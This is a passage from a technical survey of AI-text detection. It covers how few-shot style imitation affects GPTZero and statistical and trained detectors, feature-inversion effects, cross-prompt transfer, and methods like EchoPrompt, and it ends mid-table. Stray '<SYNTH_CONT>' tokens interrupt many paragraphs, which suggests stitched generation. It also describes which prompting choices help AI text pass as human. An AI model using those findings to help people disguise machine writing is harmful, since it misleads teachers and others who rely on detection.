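| Gemma 3 27B | Few-shot | 31.4 | 43.6 | 16.1 | 7.6 |

GPTZero caught at least 95% of the zero-shot texts in every genre, and usually more than 99%. Including writing samples in the prompt made a large difference for the two Google models, though their imitations never passed as human more than 55% of the time. For the two OpenAI models, samples mattered only in emails. In three of the sixteen comparisons, the zero-shot texts passed more often than the few-shot ones, by less than a tenth of a percentage point each time.

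Wang and colleagues suggest that GPTZero may be tuned to GPT output. The simplest version of this idea is weakened by the zero-shot results, where GPTZero also caught nearly all of the text by Gemini and Gemma and so evidently recognised their usual style. Perhaps its training included GPT text in a wider range of styles, which would help it recognise GPT-4o's imitations. Or GPT-4o may keep more of its own style when it imitates someone. Gemini 2.0 Flash may also have copied sentences from its samples, as Gupta and Ishihara found with Gemini 3 Pro, in which case some of the text GPTZero classified was human writing. Wang and colleagues do not report checking for this.

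Imitating an author well did not ensure that GPTZero would label the text human. On email, GPT-4o and Gemini imitated authors almost equally well, scoring about 60% on attribution and 96% on verification, but GPTZero labelled 17% of GPT-4o's emails human and 54% of Gemini's. Similarly, the verifier accepted 97% of Gemini's news articles and 21% of its blog posts as the imitated author's writing, but GPTZero labelled about a fifth of each human.

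The verifier was trained only on human texts, so it did not learn to penalise a model's habits. An email can have the right subject, greeting and vocabulary and still be recognisably AI-written. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, also distinguish resemblance to an author from statistical detectability. The distinction holds for newer models too. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 71% to 75% of the gap to an author's style after one sample, yet a simple classifier still detected their text with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95.

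### How many samples, and which ones

To test whether more samples would help, Wang and colleagues reran 1,600 of the texts with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 samples, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The number of samples barely affected any of the measures, including GPTZero's results. Most of the gain over zero-shot prompting must come from the first two samples or from the instruction that accompanies them. The researchers did not test prompts with only one sample or with the instruction alone.

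The choice of samples mattered more. These are the percentages that GPTZero labelled human, averaged over the same three generators:

| What the prompt contained | News | Email | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random samples | 8.5 | 36.8 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Five samples on a similar topic | 10.3 | 39.7 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| Five samples of similar length | 5.7 | 23.7 | 51.5 | 27.5 |
| Five random samples and the real text's opening | 15.5 | 46.5 | 22.1 | 21.7 |

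The opening was at most 50 words, and GPTZero saw only the model's continuation. The paper describes this as the strongest way to make the output look human, which is true for news and email, but samples of similar length worked better for forum posts and blogs. On forum posts, they raised the share labelled human from 11% to 52%, while verification rose only from 68% to 70%. The paper doesn't explain why matching the length had such a large effect in two genres and the opposite effect in the other two, so the result is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

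### StyloBench and scores that point the wrong way

Outsiders can't see exactly what GPTZero responds to. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven statistical detectors whose formulas are public. On some imitations these detectors did worse than guessing, because they consistently gave the human texts higher AI scores than the imitations.

Gao and colleagues' benchmark, StyloBench, has a blog half and a literary half, and only the blog half uses few-shot prompts. For blogs, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B each received the first 30 tokens of a real post, along with one to three other posts by the same blogger, and continued the post in that blogger's style. For literature, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B separately on each of seven authors, including Plato, Jane Austen and Mark Twain. The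 fine-tuned models then continued passages from the books.

All seven detectors used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, to calculate word probabilities. For comparison, Gao and colleagues ran them on M4, a collection of ordinary AI text by older models. The table gives the AUROC for some of the generators:

| Detector | ChatGPT, M4 | Qwen2.5-72B, blogs | Claude Sonnet 4, blogs | GPT-4o, blogs | Llama 3.1 8B, literature | Qwen3-4B, literature |
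|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| LogRank | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| DetectLRR | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Lastde++ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

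An AUROC of 0.09 means that in 91% of random pairs, the human text got the higher AI score. Such a detector still separates the two kinds of text quite well, but with the labels swapped. Reversing its scores would correct this for Qwen3-4B's novels but make the results much worse for Qwen2.5-72B's blog posts, and a user with an unknown text doesn't know which case applies. Entropy, which measures how uncertain GPT-J was about each next word, was already below chance on ordinary text, so its higher figures on literature don't show that it is a good detector.

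The blog results depend heavily on the generator. Few-shot posts by Qwen2.5-72B were as easy to detect as ordinary ChatGPT text, while four of the detectors did worse than chance on GPT-4o's. However, GPTZero missed only 0.5% of GPT-4o's few-shot imitations in a study by Wang and colleagues, who took their blogs from the same 2004 corpus. The two studies used different prompts, and Gao and colleagues generated at temperature 1, which makes less probable words more common. Even so, the failure of simple probability scores on GPT-4o's imitations does not mean that every detector will fail on them.

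### How a feature reverses

Gao and colleagues call their explanation the "feature-inversion trap". A feature is anything measurable about a text, such as how varied its words are. If AI text is usually less varied than human text, a detector that uses low variety as a sign of AI will work well on ordinary text. But if a model imitating one author produces text that is more varied than the author's own, the same detector will rate the author's writing as more likely to be AI-generated than the imitation.

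The researchers measured two features that behave in this way. They used language models to turn each word, and separately each sentence, into a point in space, and estimated how many dimensions the points spread across. More dimensions mean more variety. They compared ordinary texts from the XSum news collection with passages by Jane Austen and Phi-4's imitations of them:

| | News, human | News, AI | Austen | Imitation of Austen |
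|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word variety | 10.00 | 6.58 | 12.03 | 13.08 |
| Sentence variety | 5.28 | 3.28 | 4.44 | 5.43 |
| Sum | 15.28 | 9.86 | 16.47 | 18.51 |

Based on these group figures, a detector that adds the two numbers and labels a text "AI" if the sum is below 12.5 would classify both kinds of news text correctly. It would miss the Austen imitation, however, labeling both it and the real Austen human. Raising the threshold to 17.5 would make the detector worse, because it would then label Austen "AI" and still label the imitation human. Any threshold high enough to catch the imitation would also flag Austen.

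To look for such reversals more generally, Gao and colleagues took the internal numbers that GPT-2, a small older model, computes for each text. Their method can be shown with the two features above:

1. Subtract the human values from the AI values in each domain. This gives v_G = (−3.42, −2.00) for general text and v_S = (1.05, 0.99) for the author's domain.
2. Choose a weighting w of the features, scaled to length 1. The gap between AI and human text under that weighting is w · v_G in one domain and w · v_S in the other.
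3. Multiply the two gaps. The product is negative if the gap changes sign between domains, and more strongly negative the larger the reversal.
4. Find the w that makes the product as low as possible. Here it is about (0.80, 0.60). Under this weighting, AI text scores 3.9 below human text in news and 1.4 above it in Austen's domain.

The real calculation uses hundreds of numbers per text and sums the products over many sets of four texts, one of each kind. The sum equals wᵀAw, where A adds up ½(v_G v_Sᵀ + v_S v_Gᵀ) over the sets. The best w is the eigenvector of A with the smallest eigenvalue, which standard software can find.

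Gao and colleagues then measured the gap between AI and human text along this direction in 45 sets of texts. For six of the detectors, the rank correlation between this gap and the AUROC exceeded 0.77 in absolute value. They also shuffled the words of texts until no meaning was left and sorted the results along the same direction. The detectors still tended to distinguish texts at one end from those at the other, but could barely do so when the texts were sorted along an unrelated direction. This is fair evidence that the detectors respond to something the direction captures.

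Zeng and Nini's results suggest that the reversal in word variety also occurs outside novels. GPT-4o's imitations of emails, text messages and tweets had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' writing. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and GPT-4o did so less, even when given samples of the author's writing.

### Other explanations for the reversals

Personalisation may not be the only cause of the reversals. StyloBench has no zero-shot texts by the same generators on the same subjects for comparison. The generators, genre and prompts all changed between M4 and the blog half, so the samples may account for only part of the fall.

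In the literary half, the books may have been in GPT-J's training data. Famous novels circulate widely online, so the human text may have scored as machine-written regardless of how good the imitation was, for the same reason that the US Constitution did with Binoculars. The differences between authors are at least consistent with this. On Llama 3.1 8B's imitations, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.05 for Austen and 0.53 for Dostoyevsky. The literary excerpts printed in the paper have also lost most of their full stops, which makes the figures for sentence variety less trustworthy.

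Trained detectors failed differently. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model often used as a classifier, on M4, where it reached an AUROC of 0.999. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 on the blogs and 0.53 on the literary texts, so its rankings were close to random on average but not reversed. When trained on literary imitations instead, it scored above 0.999 on new ones but only 0.68 on the blogs.

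## Detectors trained on one prompting method and tested on another

The RoBERTa detector of Gao and colleagues was almost perfect on new texts of the kind it had trained on and poor on other kinds. We can't tell why from their experiment, because the generator, the genre and the prompt all changed together. Xia and colleagues changed them one at a time. They found that most changes of prompt reduced a trained detector's accuracy only slightly on average, but that few-shot text was an exception.

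### Six prompts and 336 detectors

The benchmark has 3,000 human-written texts in each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews, and answers to factual questions. For every human text, seven open models each wrote a text on the same topic with each of the six prompting methods. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Solar Pro, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. All date from 2024 or early 2025.

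| Prompting method | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The topic and a target length |
| Zero-shot, step by step | The same, plus "Let's think step by step" |
| One-shot, step by step | One human text, divided into stages that explain how to write such a text, then the new topic |
| Style example | One human text, an instruction to copy its style and ignore its subject, then the new topic |
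| 3-shot | Three human texts, presented as the model's own earlier replies, then the new topic |
| Self-refinement | The zero-shot prompt, then up to three rounds in which the model criticises and revises its own text |

The style-example prompt is a minimal form of style imitation that uses one example. The three texts in the 3-shot prompt come from the same collection but not from one chosen author, so they show the model the style of a genre more than that of an individual.

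Xia and colleagues removed obvious giveaways from the AI texts, such as an opening "Certainly!", bullet points and section titles. They then fine-tuned two small language models, DeBERTa and a multilingual version of RoBERTa, as detectors for each of the 168 combinations of prompt, generator and domain, which made 336 detectors. They used half of the texts for training and about a third for testing, so a typical test set had 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts.

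### One row of the grid

To test the effect of the prompt, Xia and colleagues kept the generator and domain fixed. For example, they trained a detector on Llama's zero-shot answers and tested it on Llama's answers from all six prompts. Its six accuracies form one row of a grid, and those of the detectors trained on the other five prompts form the other rows. The main grid averages these results over all seven generators and four domains.

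RoBERTa detectors trained on zero-shot text averaged 97.8% accuracy on new zero-shot text and only slightly less on the style-example, step-by-step and self-refined texts. On 3-shot text, their accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%. Detectors trained on 3-shot text scored in the same range on text from the other prompts.

A fall in accuracy from 98% to 85% understates how much worse the detector becomes at catching AI text. Every test set in a row contains the same 1,000 human texts, and the detector classifies them the same way each time, so all the additional errors are AI texts that it missed. Suppose a detector makes 40 errors on the 2,000 texts in the zero-shot test, 20 of them on human texts. At 85% accuracy it makes 300 errors. Twenty are still on human texts, so it has missed 280 of the 1,000 AI texts, and its false-negative rate has risen from 2% to 28%. Under the same assumption,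 a detector with 89% accuracy misses 20% of the AI texts, and one with 80% accuracy misses 38%.

### Few-shot text is different, but still detectable

One possible explanation is that exemplars make a model's writing so human that little is left to detect. In that case, detectors trained on 3-shot text should also have trouble with new 3-shot text. Mostly they did not. These are the averages for the RoBERTa detectors when the training and test prompts matched, calculated from the 28 results that the paper gives for each prompt:

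| Prompting method | Average accuracy | Lowest result | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, step by step | 98.9% | 93.1% | DeepSeek, answers |
| Self-refinement | 98.7% | 91.9% | DeepSeek, answers |
| Zero-shot | 97.8% | 84.8% | Llama, answers |
| Zero-shot, step by step | 97.4% | 83.2% | Mistral, answers |
| Style example | 97.3% | 86.5% | DeepSeek, answers |
| 3-shot | 96.2% | 78.2% | Llama, news |

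The 3-shot prompt comes last, but only 1.6 points behind the zero-shot prompt. Training a detector of the same size and design on few-shot text recovers most of the performance that a detector trained on zero-shot text loses on few-shot text. Few-shot text therefore still contains signs of machine writing, but they differ from the signs a detector learns from zero-shot text.

Broken down by domain, the same RoBERTa results look like this:

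| Domain | Zero-shot | 3-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Reviews | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| News | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Answers | 93.3% | 89.7% |

On abstracts, the 3-shot texts were slightly easier to detect than the zero-shot ones. On news, the 3-shot texts were harder to detect, but only because of Llama's articles. The RoBERTa detector scored 78% and the DeBERTa detector 79% on Llama's 3-shot articles, while both scored at least 99% on its zero-shot articles. RoBERTa averaged 99.6% on the 3-shot articles from the other six generators. The exemplars seem to have brought Llama's articles closer to human writing, since even a detector trained on such articles missed many of them or wrongly flagged many human-written ones.

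In an earlier experiment, *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) trained RoBERTa detectors on ChatGPT's output from one prompt and tested them on three. Detectors transferred well between prompts that produced similar text. They also transferred better if their training texts were close to human writing, presumably because a detector that has learned to make fine distinctions can also make coarse ones. If the 3-shot texts in the grid were simply more human, then detectors trained on them should have coped well with the other five prompts. Instead, they lost about as much performance as detectors going the other way, which suggests that the 3-shot texts differ in kind from the rest.

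### What else the 3-shot prompt changed

The exemplars may not cause that difference, because the 3-shot prompt also omits the target length and other details, as it does for the reviews. For abstracts, the prompt ends with only the title, so the model has to infer from the three earlier exchanges that it should reply with an abstract, and it does not always do so.

For a paper on the electronic properties of an iron-based superconductor, DeepSeek's zero-shot text reads like an ordinary abstract ("We observe prominent satellite bands..."). Its 3-shot text is written from an outsider's point of view, introduced as "a structured summary", and divided into labelled sections such as "Key Observations" and "Research Implications". It is also about twice as long as the human abstract. The cleaning step removed bullet points but not these labels. A detector trained on such texts could score very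 well by recognising the labels, which would help explain the 99.3% on abstracts. The training data of a detector trained on ordinary abstracts would not contain them.

The style-example prompt also includes a human text and omits the target length, but it says plainly what to write. Detectors trained on other prompts had little trouble with its output. This suggests that the missing instruction is part of the explanation, but doesn't prove it, because one exemplar may have less influence than three.

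Results for the question-answering domain alone would be more informative. Both the zero-shot and the 3-shot prompt in that domain end with a question, which is a clear enough request in itself, and differ only in the exemplars and the target length. If detection performance drops as much on answers as on abstracts, the exemplars are probably responsible. The data are public, so other researchers could check this.

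Averaging over 28 settings can also hide differences among the other prompts. On Llama's reviews, detectors trained on text from the one-shot step-by-step prompt did much worse on text from several of the others, even though neither the training text nor the test text was 3-shot.

### New generators and new domains

Xia and colleagues ran two more sets of tests, using only zero-shot text. The first set kept the domain fixed and changed the generator. Detectors transferred fairly consistently among most of the models, but those trained on text by Qwen or Solar did poorly on text by Llama. Qwen and Solar write similarly, for example in how often they use the past tense and the word "it", while Llama writes differently. Testing a Qwen-trained detector only on Solar text would therefore overstate how well it generalises.

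The second set of tests kept the generator fixed and changed the domain. Scores fell the most here, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news. Abstracts may be poor training data because both human and AI abstracts are so uniform in style. A detector can then tell them apart by signs that news stories lack.

Baidya and colleagues also found that domain matters more than generator. They trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on answers by five open models. Within the original collection of questions, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five. On the second collection, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, which is close to guessing. ELECTRA, a model of the same general type, kept an AUROC of at least 0.91 on that collection, so the loss also depends on which model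 is fine-tuned.

The ranking is less clear in a larger study with a different kind of detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez et al., 2026) covered 30 generators and ten domains. Its detectors used only measurable features of the language, such as word frequencies and sentence structure. They were scored by macro F1, which weights performance on human and AI texts equally. Leaving the test domain out of the training data lowered macro F1 from 0.90 to 0.80 on average. Leaving out the test generator's whole family lowered it slightly more, from 0.74 to 0.62. Many of these generators are several years old and differ from one another more than recent assistants do, which may be why changing the generator lowered scores more than changing the domain.

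There is also no reliable rule about which domain to train on. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, found that detectors trained on questions and answers often transferred better than those trained on film reviews. In the English benchmark, however, answers and product reviews were both good training sources.

Newer models from the same company can also count as new generators. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa detectors on several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Detectors could transfer well from one generation to another but badly in the reverse direction.

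### Eighty features and a worked case

To explain these losses, Xia and colleagues calculated, for each of their 80 linguistic features, how far the contrast between human and AI text shifts from training to testing:

gap = (feature's value in human text) − (feature's value in AI text)

shift = (gap in the training data) − (gap in the test data)

They then took the absolute value of the correlation between the feature's shift and the detector's accuracy across all the cells of a grid. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that the shift predicts accuracy better.

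The television antenna review from the first section can serve as an example. The paper counts the short sentences, those of ten words or fewer, in the human review and in each of Llama's versions. The real calculation uses whole sets of reviews, but the arithmetic is the same. For a detector trained on the one-shot step-by-step prompt, it goes as follows:

| Test text | Short sentences, human | Short sentences, AI | Gap | Shift |
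|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, step by step (as in training) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-refinement | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3-shot | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Zero-shot | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Zero-shot, step by step | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Style example | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

This detector's training data contained human reviews with short sentences and AI reviews without them, so it could reasonably learn that a short sentence means a human author. Under that rule, "Highly recommend!" in a zero-shot review would wrongly count as evidence of a human author. A detector trained on zero-shot reviews does not have the reverse problem, because a review with no short sentences looks even more like AI text than the AI reviews in its training data.

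The overall figures for Llama's reviews fit this account. The correlation between accuracy and the shift in short sentences is above 0.7 for both kinds of detector, and accuracy drops sharply when detectors trained on the one-shot step-by-step prompt are tested on other prompts.

### Why the correlations are weak overall

When the results for all generators and domains are pooled, the same feature has a correlation of 0.07 with the DeBERTa detectors' accuracy and 0.04 with the RoBERTa detectors'. The highest correlations for any feature are 0.109 for passive voice with DeBERTa and 0.116 for the present tense with RoBERTa. Squaring these shows that each feature accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Both correlations still pass a strict test of statistical significance because the pooled grids contain 1,008 cells, enough for even a tiny correlation to pass.

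Part of the reason is that generators respond differently to prompts. Given step-by-step instructions, one model may stop writing short sentences, and another may stop using the word "we". Detectors also learn different things from the same texts. The frequency of "it" correlates at 0.39 with RoBERTa's accuracy on new generators and at 0.24 with DeBERTa's. Pooling the results combines settings where a feature matters with many where it doesn't.

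Another reason is that Xia and colleagues define the shift with a sign. If going from zero-shot to 3-shot text gives a shift of −1, going from 3-shot to zero-shot gives +1, and the matched tests give 0. Suppose accuracy is 85% in both mismatched tests and 98% in the matched ones. The correlation is then exactly zero, even though accuracy is lower whenever the feature shifts. A correlation with signed shifts can only detect features that make transfer worse in one direction than in the other. Accuracy falls in both directions between zero-shot and 3-shot text, so this analysis is badly suited to explaining the study's main result. Using the absolute value of each shift would be a simple improvement.

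Significant correlations are harder to find for changes of domain because there are only 112 cells. Passive voice has a correlation of almost 0.30 there, nearly three times its value for changes of prompt, but only the smaller correlation passes the strict test. The lack of a significant feature is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that many small differences act together.

The high correlations in single settings also need some caution. Chance will have inflated the highest values somewhat, because the researchers looked for the strongest among 80 features across 56 combinations of generator, domain and detector type. Even a correlation of 0.76 doesn't prove that a detector uses the feature. A prompt that removes short sentences also changes vocabulary, tone and length, and the detector may be responding to any of those.

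Xia and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a cause would take a controlled intervention. One could join the short sentences in zero-shot reviews, leave the wording otherwise unchanged, and see whether the detector's verdicts change. Sandhan and colleagues made small, superficial edits of this kind to AI texts, and these changed a different detector's verdicts. Adding quotation marks and an attribution lowered its accuracy by 3.3% to 8.5%, while adding minor typos unexpectedly raised it.

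A feature can also matter for detection without explaining any of the losses. El Attar and colleagues found that lexical richness, the variety of a text's vocabulary, was the only group of features that helped consistently across generators and domains. On unseen domains and generators, their detector's macro F1 was 0.81 with all 284 features, 0.58 without the three measures of lexical richness, and 0.89 with those three alone. Xia and colleagues reported a correlation of only about 0.03 between a similar measure of vocabulary and accuracy on new prompts.

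The two results are compatible. A feature that separates human from AI text by about the same amount under every prompt barely shifts between prompts, so it can't predict where a detector will fail. But El Attar and colleagues tested only generators that continued the first 30 words of human texts, and they leave few-shot prompts to future work. In Zeng and Nini's experiments, GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' writing, so even this feature may behave differently when the prompt includes exemplars.

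### Training on many prompting methods

Xia and colleagues trained each of their 336 detectors on text from a single prompting method, so they did not test whether adding few-shot text to a detector's training data helps. That would be the obvious remedy if a detector fails on few-shot text because it has never seen any.

Other experiments have tried mixed training, though mostly without few-shot prompts:

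- *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (2024) found that detectors trained on different prompts learned different features, and that a detector trained on the full mix scored high in every case.
- *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) compared AI texts produced with 200 different rewriting prompts to texts produced with only one. The detector has a language model rewrite each text before judging it. Training on the varied prompts raised its AUROC by 2.64 points when Gemini 1.5 Pro did the rewriting and by 0.82 points when Llama 3 8B did.

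The gains in the second study are modest, and the test texts came from the varied collection. The results therefore show the benefit of training a detector on prompts it will later face, which is easier than detecting text from new ones.

Some evidence suggests that variety in the training data can also help with unfamiliar text. El Attar and colleagues' detector had a macro F1 of 0.56 on new OpenAI text when trained only on text from OpenAI's models, and 0.61 when trained on every model family except OpenAI's. The second training set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. For each of the other six families, training on that family alone worked better than training on the rest.

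Developers already use mixed training. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes a detector trained on text by GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with prompts for rewriting, polishing, expanding and summarising. In all of these, the model transforms a human text. The training data includes no new texts that a model wrote after seeing samples, the method that caused the largest loss in the grid. Commercial detectors, which are also trained broadly, still missed 13% of the imitations in Epoch AI's test.

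Another option is to adjust an existing detector without retraining its underlying model. Sandhan and colleagues represent each text as a point based on its style and calculate the average position of human texts and of AI texts. To adapt to a new generator, they produce about 25 texts with it and update only the AI average. This substantially improved detection of text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. One could do the same with 25 few-shot texts, but if few-shot and zero-shot texts differ in style, a single average might not represent either group well.

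The benchmark of Xia and colleagues already has the data for a proper test of mixed training. One detector would train on 250 AI texts from each of the six prompts, and another on 1,500 from the zero-shot prompt, so that both have the same amount of data. The mixed detector would probably do much better on 3-shot text, because detectors trained on 3-shot text did well on it. A third detector, trained on 300 texts from each of the five prompts other than the 3-shot one, would show whether variety helps with a prompting method absent from its training data. There is less reason to expect that it would, since training on any one of those five prompts left accuracy on 3-shot text below 90%.

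## Detectors based on word probabilities and the prompt they cannot see

Trained detectors do badly on few-shot text partly because their training data contained none. Statistical detectors avoid this problem because they use no labelled training data, but they calculate each word's probability without the prompt that the generator had when it chose the word. Words that the prompt made likely can then look unlikely, as they did in GPT-4's paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist.

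### What leaving out the prompt does to the score

Call the prompt c and the text x. The generator draws x from p(x | c), the probability of each possible text given the prompt. A scorer without the prompt can do no better than to use the true marginal probability:

p(x) = Σ p(c) × p(x | c), summed over all prompts c

This is the average of the generator's probabilities over every prompt that people might send, weighted by how often they send it. For one text, leaving out the prompt lowers the log-probability by log p(x | c) − log p(x). The average of this difference over all prompts and texts is

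E[log p(x | c) − log p(x)] = I(X; C)

The equation is the definition of I(X; C), the mutual information between prompts and texts, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Mutual information is zero if the text does not depend on the prompt and positive otherwise. The difference can still be negative for a single text if its prompt made it less likely than other prompts would have.

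In an invented example, a 500-token text has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token with the prompt and −2.4 without it, so its perplexity is 7.4 with the prompt and 11.0 without. A detector that labels any text with a perplexity below 9 as AI would catch this one only if it had the prompt. The total log-probability of the text differs by 500 × 0.4, or 200. If that were also the average difference over all texts, the mutual information between the prompt and the text would be 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 289 bits.

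A short instruction cannot cause a gap this large for an ideal scorer, because the mutual information cannot exceed the information in the prompts. Suppose people only ever sent two prompts, equally often, one about kettles and one about capybaras. The average loss over the whole text would be at most log 2, or 0.69. Once the text has mentioned a capybara, the scorer's probabilities reflect the topic, and the missing prompt makes no further difference. A prompt that includes a long article or several writing samples contains much more information, so leaving it out can cause a larger loss.

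Exemplars may therefore widen the gap. The mutual information of a few-shot prompt splits into two parts:

I(X; instruction and exemplars) = I(X; instruction) + I(X; exemplars | instruction)

The second part is never negative, and it is large if the model picks up names, phrases or habits from the exemplars. But exemplars also change what the model writes, so few-shot text will not necessarily score as less probable than zero-shot text. If the exemplars lead the model to write plainer prose, the text could become more probable even to a scorer that lacks the prompt.

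Real detectors also use a stand-in model with its own probabilities, q(x), and this adds a term:

E[log p(x | c) − log q(x)] = I(X; C) + D(p‖q)

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over the generator's texts. It grows as the stand-in's probabilities move away from the true marginal. A small, old stand-in can assign AI text a low probability whatever the prompt was, so a poor result alone does not show that the missing prompt caused it. Human writing also has a context that the detector cannot see, such as an essay question or a news event. The missing prompt harms detection only if it lowers the scores of AI texts by more than the missing context lowers those of human texts.

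### Supplying the prompt again

An early experiment gave the detectors the missing prompt. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat summarise news texts, with a limit of 200 tokens. The prompt was a one-line request followed by the text. They used ten statistical detectors to compare the summaries with 200 human samples from the XSum news collection. Nine detectors calculated probabilities with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and the tenth, Binoculars, used two versions of another small model, Phi-1.5.

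| Detector | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Log-rank | 0.485 | 0.999 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| NPR | 0.560 | 0.934 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

Every detector's score rose by at least 0.1, and some went from chance level to nearly perfect. Summarising is an extreme case, though, because the prompt contains the whole article and the summary depends heavily on it. A detector would be missing much less information if the prompt were only an instruction to write a story about a lost dog.

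The results with the prompt also make it look more useful than it is. Taguchi and colleagues placed the prompt before the AI texts but scored the human texts on their own. Putting an article before its summary makes the summary more probable, whether a person or a model wrote the summary, so part of the gain may come from this unequal treatment. A fair test would give both kinds of text the same context. It would also be closer to what a teacher could do, since a teacher knows the assignment and can put it before every essay.

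Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars worked best without the prompt. Both compare the actual words with those a language model would predict at the same points, which probably cancels some of the effect of the missing prompt. Fast-DetectGPT does this by drawing alternative words from a language model, while the older DetectGPT replaces a few words and measures how far the probability of the text falls.

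Detection accuracy also depends on the amount of sampling. When both methods replaced 10% of the words and made five altered copies of each text, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.640 and DetectGPT 0.453. Replacing every word in ten copies raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.821, and using 10,000 copies did not raise it further.

### Restoring a generic prompt

A detector rarely has the real prompt, but it can supply a generic one. In August 2026, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, proposed EchoPrompt, a method based on what they call latent prompt restoration. It works as follows:

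1. Put a fixed introduction before the text. It tells the model that it is an AI assistant and that it wrote the following text in reply to a user's request.
2. Have a post-trained model, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, calculate the log-probability of each word after this introduction.
3. Have the corresponding base model calculate the log-probability of each word without the introduction.
4. Subtract the base model's figure from the post-trained model's at each word and average the differences. A high score means AI.

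Written as a formula, the score is

(1/(n − 1)) × Σ [log P_inst(x_t | introduction, earlier words) − log P_base(x_t | earlier words)]

with the sum running from the second word to the last. Suppose the word "Overall" has a probability of 0.30 in step 2 and 0.10 in step 3. It adds log 3, or 1.10, to the sum. If "grudgingly" has probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0004, it subtracts 0.69. The base model's figure corrects for words that are common in any kind of writing.

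The introduction is the same for every text and contains nothing about the topic, so the only information it restores from a real prompt is that someone asked an assistant for the text. Bao and colleagues measured its effect by scoring 1,000 pairs of human and AI texts with and without the introduction, using the same base model both times. With Llama 3.2 3B, the introduction raised the average log-probability of AI text by 0.039 per token and lowered that of human text by 0.038. Over 500 tokens, these changes would add up to a difference of about 38 in total log-probability. The introduction raised the log-probability of AI text relative to human text in all eight comparisons (four base models on two sets of texts), though sometimes by less than half as much.

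Most of EchoPrompt's performance with Llama models comes from comparing the post-trained model with the base model. Removing the introduction lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points with Llama 3.1 8B and by 12 to 15 points with Qwen2.5 3B. The most useful part of the introduction was the statement that the text was a reply to a request. Telling the Llama model only that it was a helpful assistant added about 1.5 points.

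The tests used three collections of texts, the largest of which was the benchmark from *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). With Llama 3 8B as the stand-in, EchoPrompt had an average AUROC of 0.956. Binoculars reached 0.901 with the same models, and IRM ("implicit reward model") reached 0.949. IRM is the closest competitor because it compares a post-trained model with its base model, though it adds no introduction.

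EchoPrompt's performance depends heavily on the choice of stand-in. With Qwen2.5 3B, its average fell to 0.717, below the 0.764 of the much simpler log-rank method. EchoPrompt also did worse, with an AUROC of 0.825, on text by GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models that complete text without acting as assistants. Bao and colleagues expected this, because such text was never a reply to a request. With three Llama stand-ins, the average AUROC rose from 0.758 on texts of up to 40 words to 0.989 on texts of 321 to 360 words.

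### Taking context away

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduces Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), which hides part of the text and measures how much each word depends on the hidden part, without trying to restore the prompt. A single model, Falcon-7B, calculates the probability of each word twice, once from everything before it in the text and once from only the token immediately before it.

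Suppose that the text so far is "The kettle is" and that only three words could follow. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next word | Probability after "The kettle is" | Probability after "is" alone | Gain in log-probability | Gain minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| old | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.48 |
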